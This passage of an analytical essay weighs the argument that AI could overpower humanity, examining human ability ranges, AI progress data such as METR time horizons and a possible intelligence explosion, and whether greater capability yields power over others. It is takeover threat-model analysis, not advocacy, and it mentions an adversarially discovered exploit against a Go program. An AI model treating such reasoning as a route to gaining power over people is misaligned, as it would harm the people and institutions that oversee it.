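Some abilities do have a true zero. A person who sorts 60 cards a minute really is twice as fast as one who sorts 30. The psychologist David Wechsler, who later designed some of the most widely used IQ tests, collected about ninety sets of such measurements in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935). They covered bodily traits as well as skills, and the samples ran from about 200 people to nearly 100,000. To keep freak cases from deciding the result, Wechsler ignored the highest and the lowest person in every thousand and divided the value for the 999th by the value for the 2nd. Some of the ratios were:

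| Measure | Ratio between the extremes |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| A hard learning test | 3.81 |

Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than is commonly supposed. For mental skills the ratios lie mostly between 2 and 4, and a defender of premise 1 could fairly call that narrow. (The figure for IQ should not be in the list. Testers at that time divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age, but a year of mental age is not a fixed amount of ability, and they believed that mental growth stopped at about 15.)

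The choice of extremes matters more for the argument about pluralism than it did for Wechsler. Leaving out the top person in every thousand would exclude eight million people today, and would surely have excluded Einstein. This makes little difference if the number of people falls quickly towards the top of the ability range, but otherwise Wechsler removed the people whose lead over everyone else is in question.

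The tasks were also simple. The collection had no figures for proving theorems or planning a campaign, and the ratios tend to rise as tasks become more complex. The psychologist William Stephenson, reviewing the book in 1936, thought Wechsler could have found much larger ratios on purely mental tests. He cited an intelligence test that about 400 applicants to University College London took each year, on which scores near the two extremes were 50 and 400, a ratio of 8.

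Part of the reason was that applicants had a limited time for each question. Suppose the limit is 20 seconds, and one applicant needs 15 seconds for a typical question while another needs 25. The first applicant is less than twice as fast, but gets nearly every question right, while the second gets almost none right. A deadline can turn a modest difference in speed into an enormous difference in score. Deadlines are also common outside tests, such as in a battle or an auction, where the right answer may be worthless if it comes a minute late.

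Training is another complication. Wechsler used "capacity" to mean "ability". *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, a note from psychologist Eric Turkheimer's Genetics and Human Agency project, objects that a capacity is what something could hold, like the space in a car boot, whereas an IQ score is like the number of suitcases in it now. Current performance can be far below what practice would make possible. Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported in 1980 that one student could repeat 79 after about 230 hours of practice. Memory span varies little among people who have not practised, but including this one student widens the range to more than tenfold.

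Premise 1 depends on people's current performance, because untrained talent gives nobody an advantage. But a gap due to training is easier for others to close. A thousand years ago, the few people who could read and write were far ahead of everyone else at those tasks, but schools have since removed most of that lead.

### Differences in output at work

Workers' output varies more in more complex jobs. In *Individual Differences in Output Variability as a Function of Job Complexity* (1990), John Hunter, Frank Schmidt and Michael Judiesch combined studies of how much individual workers produced. They corrected for measurement error and for employers having already turned away weaker applicants. Excluding sales jobs, where the variation was higher still, the standard deviation of output was about 19 per cent of average output in low-complexity jobs, 32 per cent in medium-complexity jobs and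 48 per cent in the most complex jobs. In a routine job, a worker one standard deviation above the average therefore produces about 1.5 times as much as a worker one standard deviation below it (1.19 ÷ 0.81). In a highly complex job, the ratio is about 2.8.

A much larger figure comes from computer programming. In *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (1968), Sackman, Erikson and Grant tested whether programmers find errors faster when they work directly at a terminal than when they hand in a program and wait for the result. They found that direct work was faster, but they were more impressed by the "striking individual differences". Among twelve experienced programmers, the slowest took 170 hours on a task that the fastest did in 6, a ratio of 28 to 1 that people in the software industry have quoted ever since.

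Lampson (1967) complained that the first report of the experiment did not discuss what its numbers meant. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, showed that the ratio compared people working under different conditions, since some used a terminal and others waited two hours for each result. Among people working under the same conditions, the ratio was at most 14 to 1. Three of the twelve also wrote their programs in assembly language, in which the programmer spells out each step for the machine, while the others used a more convenient language. Without those three, the ratio falls to 9.5 to 1.

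Comparing the slowest person with the fastest is also misleading because the gap grows as more people are tested, since a larger group is more likely to include someone even slower. Prechelt therefore gathered data on 614 people and 61 tasks and compared typical members of the slowest and fastest quarters. The ratio was usually between 2 and 3. The standard deviation was about half the average, close to the 48 per cent that Hunter and colleagues found for complex jobs. That agreement makes the often-repeated ratios of 20 or 30 to 1 hard to believe for ordinary programming.

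These data may still understate the real differences. Many of the subjects were computer science students with similar training. Many also stopped before their work was correct, so some of the difference in ability affected the quality of their work rather than the hours they spent. Working time is also a poor measure for tasks that some people cannot do at all. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100, according to AI Impacts, and no ratio can express that difference. More time might have helped some of those who scored zero, but probably not all.

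### How small differences compound

Wechsler thought that geniuses are only slightly more capable than people who are merely very able, but that this slight difference leads to a vast one in what they produce. William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, later suggested how this could happen. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), he counted the publications and patents of researchers in laboratories and university departments. Most had produced little, and a few had produced a great deal. The most productive people in a laboratory often had at least ten times the output of the least productive.

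*William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* retells the explanation that a researcher has to clear eight hurdles to publish a paper. They include finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, and persisting with revisions. If the rate of publication is proportional to the chance of clearing all eight, it is proportional to the product of the eight chances. Someone whose chance at every hurdle is 50 per cent higher than a colleague's will therefore publish about 26 times as much (1.5⁸). A chance near zero at any one hurdle brings the whole product near zero.

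The effect is even clearer in a task of many steps where one mistake ruins the result. If a person gets each step right with probability r, and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting n steps right in a row is rⁿ:

| Reliability per step | 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.005 | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

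A person who gets each step of a task right 99% of the time is only 10% more likely to succeed on a single step than a person who gets it right 90% of the time. If a task has 50 steps and all of them must go right, the first person succeeds about 61% of the time and the second about 0.5%, a ratio of nearly 120. The gap between the same two people therefore depends on the length of the task. A psychologist who tests them on short puzzles will find them nearly equal, while an employer who gives them long projects will think one far more able than the other.

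This calculation assumes that nobody notices a mistake until the end. If both people can immediately see and retry a failed step, the weaker one needs about 56 attempts to complete 50 steps and the stronger one about 51. They then differ by about 10 per cent in time, rather than by a factor of 120 in their chance of success. Similarly, if a colleague catches nine in ten of the weaker person's mistakes before they do harm, the pair reach a reliability of 0.99 per step, the same as the stronger person working alone. Laboratories and armies have procedures for checking work partly for this reason, and these procedures allow groups of ordinary people to carry out plans that hardly any of them could complete alone.

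Checking works only when a colleague can recognise the mistake, which is often, but not always, easier than avoiding it. If a step requires an idea that nobody in the group can have or recognise, adding more members of the same ability will not help.

### How heavy the upper tail is

If success in many fields comes from multiplying several abilities, output should be very uneven even where each ability is not. Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis tested for this unevenness in *The Best and the Rest* (2012), using 198 samples totalling 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. In about 94 per cent of the samples, a power law fitted the data better than a normal curve. The two curves differ most at the top. If output followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of half the average, somebody with ten times the average output would be 18 standard deviations above it, so no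 such person would ever exist. Under a power law, a large enough group may well contain several such people.

O'Boyle and Aguinis compared the power law only with the normal curve, but there are other uneven distributions. Multiplying many factors, as Shockley did, produces something close to a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a normal curve. Its upper tail is also long but eventually thins out faster than a power law's. *Leaky Pipelines*, which collects examples of such multi-step processes, notes that data first described as following a power law sometimes fit a log-normal better.

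James Beck, Adam Beatty and Paul Sackett made a more basic objection in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014). They argued that the uneven distributions came largely from the kind of performance O'Boyle and Aguinis had counted, such as articles in leading journals and award nominations. These are rare, so most people have none or one and a few have several, even if people differ only moderately in skill. Samples of people who have already succeeded also leave out most ordinary performers. When Beck and colleagues looked at broader measures of how well people do their whole job, the results were closer to a normal curve.

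Success also brings further success, which readers discussing the post on Shockley raised as a rival explanation of the same data. A researcher with one early success gets more money and better collaborators, publishes more, and so attracts still more money. Two researchers of equal ability could end up with very different records because one was lucky at the start. The head of a large laboratory may also put their name on papers for which others did most of the work, so a count of papers reflects help from others and position as well as ability.

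### The yardstick the argument needs

Premise 1 has to explain why no person can dominate the rest, so the relevant measure is how well people perform against others who resist. In chess, Elo ratings measure this well. If two players' ratings differ by d, the weaker player is expected to win a share of the points equal to 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400)). AI Impacts puts human ratings at about 800 for a beginner and 2,800 for the world champion. With a difference of 2,000 points, the beginner would be expected to score about one point in 100,000 games. The formula may not be accurate for differences this large, but the range is clearly not narrow.

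However, people facing the strongest player can get help. The champion usually has rivals only a few dozen rating points behind, and a lead of 50 points gives an expected score of just 57 per cent, so anyone threatened by the best player could hire the second best. People can also pool their efforts. In 1999, Garry Kasparov played a chess game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who discussed each move with the help of several strong young players and then voted on it. Kasparov won, but it took 62 moves and far more work than beating any one of those voters would have.

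So premise 1 is false if it means that people perform about equally well on every task. It is more plausible that no person is so far ahead, on enough of the tasks that matter in a conflict, that others cannot make up the difference by cooperating or by recruiting someone nearly as good. Shared brain design supports this weaker version, because it makes anyone very unlikely to be born with a wholly new kind of ability. The large differences in output do not refute it. A researcher who publishes 26 times as much as a colleague still needs reviewers, assistants and a salary, and is no more able than the colleague to force anyone to provide them.

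The evidence for the weaker version is mostly indirect. Researchers have timed programmers and counted papers, but nobody has comparable figures for political manoeuvring or military planning, where a large lead would be more dangerous. Comparisons between people and AI also need to use the same measure for both. Wechsler's ratio of 3 between people is for a simple skill, whereas a prediction that an AI will produce a thousand times as much research as a person is about the output of a long chain of skills. An AI that was only 2.4 times as good as a person at each of Shockley's eight hurdles would publish about a thousand times as much, and some people already publish 26 times as much as others.

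## How AI has passed through the human range, and how far above it could go

Premise 2 is that AI systems could perform far above the human range. They already do on some tasks, such as chess, but on others they are still within or below it. Board-game programs took decades to go from poor human performance to the best, while general-purpose models have done so in mathematics in about five years. How far AI could surpass the best people depends partly on advantages no person has, such as running as thousands of copies.

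### Slow crossings in games

The longest records come from board games. AI Impacts found that chess programs took about forty years to climb from an Elo rating of 1,300, the level of a weak club player, to the world champion's 2,800. In draughts, a program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, and about forty years later, in 1994, Chinook beat the second-highest-rated player in history. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the distance between beginners and champions.

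AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists two cases from outside board games, the video game StarCraft and the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy. StarCraft came out in 1998 with computer opponents that could beat a novice. About 21 years later, in 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar outplayed 99.8 per cent of ranked human players at the sequel. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that doctors look for in photographs of the eye. In 1996, a neural network found nearly nine in ten of the cases that an ophthalmologist found. Getting from there to expert level took 20 years, until Google researchers reported a system about as good as ophthalmologists in 2016. This case shows little about the lower part of the human range, since untrained people cannot do the task at all.

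If programs improve at a steady rate, the share of time they spend inside the human range matches the share of the distance it takes up, so a slow crossing suggests a wide range. Chess programs spent most of the half-century before 1997, when a computer beat Garry Kasparov in a match, between the level of a weak club player and that of the champion. If the village idiot and Einstein were almost at the same point, as in Yudkowsky's drawing, the programs should have passed from one to the other in a small part of their history. AI Impacts concludes that the human range is wide compared with the space below it. It leaves open how much space lies above, so the gap between AI and people could still become much wider than the human range.

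Progress may not have been steady in the relevant sense, though. A reader of Slate Star Codex pointed out that early chess programs searched through possible continuations, whose number multiplies with every turn. Suppose a program has to examine six times as many positions to look one turn further ahead, and computers double in speed every eighteen months. Each additional turn then takes almost four years, so programs gain about ten turns in forty years. If this is what raised their ratings from 1,300 to 2,800, each turn was worth about 150 points. The slow climb would then reflect an inefficient method that used up most of the gains in hardware, and a better method could cross the same range much faster.

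### Alexander's attempts to save the scale

Scott Alexander writes in the Slate Star Codex essay that he once found Yudkowsky's scale convincing and cited Go to support it. In 1997 the best Go program could beat an eleven-year-old only with a head start of eleven stones. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, but in March 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Programs took six months to go from first beating a professional to beating the champion, but about twenty years if we count from the game against the child. After looking at the longer records, Alexander decided he had to explain why AI crosses the human range slowly if people's brains are so alike.

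Harmful mutations explain why people differ, but he thought they did not solve the puzzle, because the difference between a mouse and an average person should still be much larger than the difference between an average person and Einstein. He then suggested that brains may be very powerful but built for other purposes. He imagined a girl whose parents have locked her expensive gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, so she builds a slow calculator out of blocks in the game. Weak chess players may likewise use almost none of their brain's power for chess, and so play about as badly as anyone could. This explanation fits driving less well, because driving relies on vision and coordination, which brains are built for, yet in 2017 self-driving cars also seemed to be stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

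Perhaps machines are superhuman at some parts of a task and subhuman at others, and the average happens to fall in the human range. Self-driving cars, for example, had faster reflexes than people but coped worse with ice. Alexander found it suspicious that the average would land there so often. Another of his readers answered that people mostly arrange contests with machines where either side might win, and not in tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

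Alexander thought the data best fitted the explanation that the scale showing a narrow human range is wrong. If mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200, most of the distance from mouse to Einstein is inside the human range, and AI that improves steadily will spend most of its time there. He found weak support for this in brain size. In a sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a difference nearly as large as that between the smallest of these brains and a large chimpanzee's.

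This would count against premise 1 but in favour of premise 2. If evolution produced such a large increase in a few million years, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Alexander compared intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent, but once it existed, engineers could make it bigger by adding more hydrogen.

### Faster crossings by general models

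Each of these programs could do only one thing. General models, which learn from large bodies of text and then practise many kinds of problem, have passed through the human range in mathematics much faster. In October 2021 OpenAI researchers reported that even the largest language models often failed at word problems for primary-school pupils. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school pupils. A year later the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores.

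In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The company published the proof with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room it takes to turn a needle, in every dimension. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case the year before. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are distributed, since 1859.

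These proofs are better evidence for premise 2 than a perfect contest score, because a contest score can't separate two contestants who both get everything right, while an open problem is one that no person has yet solved. The proofs still don't show how far above people the models are, since human mathematicians might have needed another year or another century for local smoothing.

In physics, part of AI's advantage is how much work it can do. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Several of its answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors. An expert could have done any of these calculations, but there are few such experts,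 and a day of their time costs much more than $3.

### What time horizons measure

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts many tasks on one scale by timing skilled people on them. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. According to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. (A rise from one hour to 27 in twenty months would mean a doubling every 4.2 months, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks.)

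The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their absolute length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) also found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

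A time horizon also depends on the kind of work. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The people who set the times were skilled but new to the project. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

Time horizons in everyday research seem to be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's trend with data from inside AI companies. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares the same models on both measures.

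Part of the difference comes from requiring 80 per cent success. Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. If agents made fatal mistakes at a constant rate, a 46 per cent success rate on three-hour tasks would imply an 80 per cent success rate on tasks of a little under one hour, rather than 12 minutes. The agents must therefore fail at many short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length, such as a vague request or missing information. These problems are common in real work, so Naam's figures matter for predicting when AI can run a laboratory, but they are less informative about how hard a clearly stated problem AI can solve.

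### Where AI still trails people

AI does worst at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. Even within AI research, OpenAI's agents succeed at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks in inference (running finished models).

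Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct outputs and works best where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration in AI progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that other tasks may not have sped up as much. There are few quick ways to check a judgment of an opponent's intentions or a plan for a campaign, so anyone judging by the proofs of 2026 may overestimate how close AI is to the best people at the skills that would matter in a conflict.

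In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel build on Susan Schneider's work and argue that this unevenness is a reason to give up the single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are very many goals and environments and no single correct way to weigh them, so two reasonable weightings can put the same two minds in opposite orders. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, adds that even where a benchmark ranks models correctly, equal steps in score need not mean equal steps in ability. Ratios of such scores therefore mean as little as ratios of IQs, unlike ratios of countable things such as hours or wins.

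Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange" because it combines strengths and weaknesses in ways that people don't. An image classifier may recognise thousands of objects but mistake one for something absurd after a change to the picture that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't think such mistakes prove a lack of intelligence, any more than optical illusions do in people. They expect AI to go on combining superhuman and subhuman abilities, in which case superintelligence may never appear.

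Premise 2 can still hold without it if AI is far ahead on the tasks that matter in a conflict. But a system can lose its lead through a weakness in one part of such a task. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games of Go against a program that normally beats professionals. He used a tactic that researchers had discovered by training another program to look for weaknesses in the first.

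### Sources of a larger gap

AI systems have several advantages over people that do not depend on how clever each system is. One is serial speed, which is how fast a single mind works through a chain of thought. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people at tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up. At ten times human speed, a year of a person's thinking would take about five weeks. Speed helps less when the thinker has to wait for cells to grow or for a court to hear a case.

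Copying makes a bigger difference. Once a developer has trained a model, the number of copies it can run depends only on hardware and running costs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, estimated that the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the hardware available for running models grew 2.5-fold. Together these allow the number of copies to grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year.

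AI also has a larger working memory. Some models can take in several hundred thousand words at once and use any part of them. Their long-term memory is weaker. A model loses what it works out in one session unless it leaves notes or the developer trains it on the results, which is one reason it resembles a new employee more than an experienced one.

If a thousand copies of an AI each attempt a different problem, the developer can train the next version on all the attempts, and every copy of that version benefits from all thousand. People have to teach one another slowly and lose much of the knowledge on the way. But AI copies also share their faults. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50 per cent chance of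 success, ten attempts at each task would solve 99.9 per cent of them. With the pattern METR found, ten attempts would solve only about two thirds.

Better algorithms raise the ability of every copy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that the efficiency of training methods grows about threefold a year, while the computation used for the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) later estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capability.

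### Many fast copies compared with one greater mind

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model, each as able as a good human researcher and ten times as fast. Together they do 100,000 person-years of work a year. UNESCO counted almost nine million full-time researchers in the world in 2018, so this is about 1 per cent of human research. If the number of copies then grew 25-fold a year, within two years they would be doing more research than all those people combined.

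A workforce of this kind is still very different from one mind 100,000 times as able as a person. Much work must be done in order because each step depends on the result of the last. Suppose a project would take one person 100 years, and any number of workers can share 90 years of it, but the other 10 years of work must be done in sequence. The copies finish the shared part in about eight hours, but the sequential part takes one copy a full year. The project is therefore finished about 100 times faster than one person could do it, not 100,000 times faster. METR makes a similar distinction when it counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task.

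Adding more copies also cannot produce an idea that is beyond every one of them, just as a thousand people who can each jump a metre and a half cannot clear a two-metre bar. The example assumed copies as able as a good researcher, so it shows how AI could produce far more than people without being able to do anything that people could not eventually do. To go further, the copies would have to become more able, and they might achieve this themselves, since their tasks include AI research.

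### AI that improves AI

In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software, the improved software does more research, and capability rises quickly without any more hardware. The outcome depends on how fast improvements become harder to find. Suppose that AI does all the research, that doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the research that the same chips can do, and that the first doubling takes twelve months:

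| Research each doubling needs, relative to the one before | Months for doublings 1 to 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1, 3.8 | 37 months |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months |
| 2.5 times as much | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4, 29.3 | 98 months |

In the top row, the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty, so each doubling comes sooner than the last until the software approaches some physical limit. In the bottom row, progress slows even though AI does all the work, so fully automating AI research is not enough to produce an explosion.

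Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into stages. More capable models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models. The extra labour may add less than it seems to, because AI researchers also need chips for experiments. If a fifth of all research time is spent waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten, even infinitely fast researchers would speed up progress only fivefold.

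The most direct evidence about the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. Mowshowitz summarises METR's conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. It saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

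A small experiment gives a similar figure for one task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers were randomly assigned one of two Claude models and had eight hours to make a training program run faster with its help. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compared two models on a task with a clear score, so it does not show how much either would help in choosing what to research.

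Davidson thinks a doubled pace of progress refutes the strictest view about bottlenecks, that extra labour achieves little without extra chips. But chip shortages could still appear later, and some better algorithms may emerge only in larger training runs. He therefore thinks an explosion "could go either way", but that full automation would make progress two to three times faster even without one. In the earlier *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden gave about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. Whether this would also open a gap between AI systems depends on how quickly rivals could follow.

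### Forecasts

METR's assessment led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that sometime in 2027 an AI company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance of the acceleration they now infer for November 2026. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration kept compounding, but she calls this a naive extrapolation. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company is aiming for an automated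 AI researcher by March 2028, while people still choose its research priorities.

Such forecasts have been both too high and too low. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she thought her guess was much too low. In November Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to her guess, though they used different and harder tasks.

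METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, could fully automate AI research. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its progress in mathematics.

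Most of these forecasts predict when AI will pass the best people, not how far beyond them it will go, so they are only indirect evidence about premise 2.

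## Whether greater ability gives people power over others

Premise 3 is that a large gap in capability gives a large gap in power. No AI has yet tried to take over a country against the will of its people, so most of the evidence has to come from humans. If ability reliably brought power, the cleverest people would run most companies and governments. Several research teams have checked this using the test scores of whole generations of men, and found that leaders are cleverer than average but seldom among the very cleverest.

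### Grace on intelligence and human success

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, doubts that intelligence overwhelms other advantages, such as money, allies and a reputation for honesty. She observes that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives seem to be only slightly cleverer than their voters, and Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2 per cent on IQ tests, is not a major force in the world.

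Grace also says that many people who become rich and famous through cleverness do it by displaying their cleverness, as comedians and songwriters do. Engineers and scientists, who use their intelligence to make decisions about the world, become rich less often. If intelligence were very useful for getting one's way, people who use it to make decisions should earn at least as much as people who display it. She allows that the difference may arise only because some fields reward a few winners. That is probably part of the explanation, since a songwriter can sell one song to millions of people, while an engineer's decision usually serves one project.

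Grace attributes human dominance over other animals to shared knowledge. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Intelligence made this possible, but hardly any of it was Bob's. The people who lived between Alice and Bob passed on their discoveries and built the banks and communication networks through which millions of strangers now work together. Grace thinks cleverness matters much less among people who share the same knowledge, since geniuses today live much as everyone else does.

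If Grace is right, one AI that was somewhat cleverer than a person would not soon have better technology than the rest of the world. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Someone twice as clever as anyone else could earn more and buy a larger share of what society produces, but could not buy technology that was twice as good. Grace makes an exception for fields that depend on their few best people, such as mathematics, where an AI slightly better than the best mathematician may also be ahead of all mathematicians combined.

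This is a strong argument against the idea that a single clever machine could quickly overpower everyone, but it is weaker against many copies of a machine, because they could form their own society. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would absorb humanity's knowledge and coordinate with each other better than people do. These systems might still lack standing, because much of a person's power depends on whether others will pay them, listen to them and let them hold office, and people can refuse all of this to an AI. An AI also builds up no wealth if its owners keep whatever it earns.

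Defenders of premise 3 usually answer that the more intelligent side wins in the end, whatever the starting positions. Grace says she knows of no reason to believe this. One possible reason is compound growth. Suppose David has 99 times as much wealth as Charlotte, but Charlotte is cleverer and increases her wealth by 10 per cent a year while David manages 3 per cent. She would overtake him after about 70 years. However, David would see her catching up for decades, and he could tax her or pass laws against her while he was still much stronger. Charlotte's greater ability is therefore enough only if it also protects her from David or makes her wealth grow too fast for him to react.

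### What top earners score

Income is only a rough measure of power, but governments record it for nearly everyone. Sweden also used to test the cognitive ability of almost all young men when it called them up for military service, so researchers can compare a man's score at 18 with his pay at 40.

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the cognitive ability of about 59,000 men with their pay over 11 years. Ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, where the men scored about one standard deviation above the average, equivalent to an IQ of 115. Above that level of pay, ability stopped rising, and the top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them. The researchers found a similar but weaker levelling-off in prestigious occupations. According to Linköping University (2023), differences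 in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to differences in their scores. Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected such a result because they thought family background and early luck, which tends to attract more luck, would matter most at the top.

The plateau may be peculiar to Sweden. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö examined more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway, and Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reproduces their summary. In both countries the link between ability and earnings was steepest among the highest earners. Men in the top 1 per cent scored a full standard deviation above men with middling incomes, and hardly any of them had very low scores. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), an earlier note on the Finnish data, reported that 29 per cent of the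 top earners had the highest of the nine test grades. Terviö called the reason for the difference from Sweden a mystery. Coarse grading is unlikely to explain it, because the Finnish and Swedish armies both graded recruits on a nine-point scale and Terviö found the same shape with finer scores.

In all three countries, the average top earner is clever but not a genius. This would be true even if extra ability always raised earnings. Suppose that ability and earnings both follow normal curves and have a correlation of 0.4, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The top 1 per cent of earners average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in earnings, so we should expect them to average 0.4 × 2.67 = 1.07 standard deviations above the mean in ability, or an IQ of 116. Many men of moderate ability have good luck or other talents, and they outnumber the geniuses. A modest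 average at the top is therefore not evidence that extra ability stops raising earnings, although a flat line among the highest earners, as in Sweden, would be.

### Who runs companies and governments

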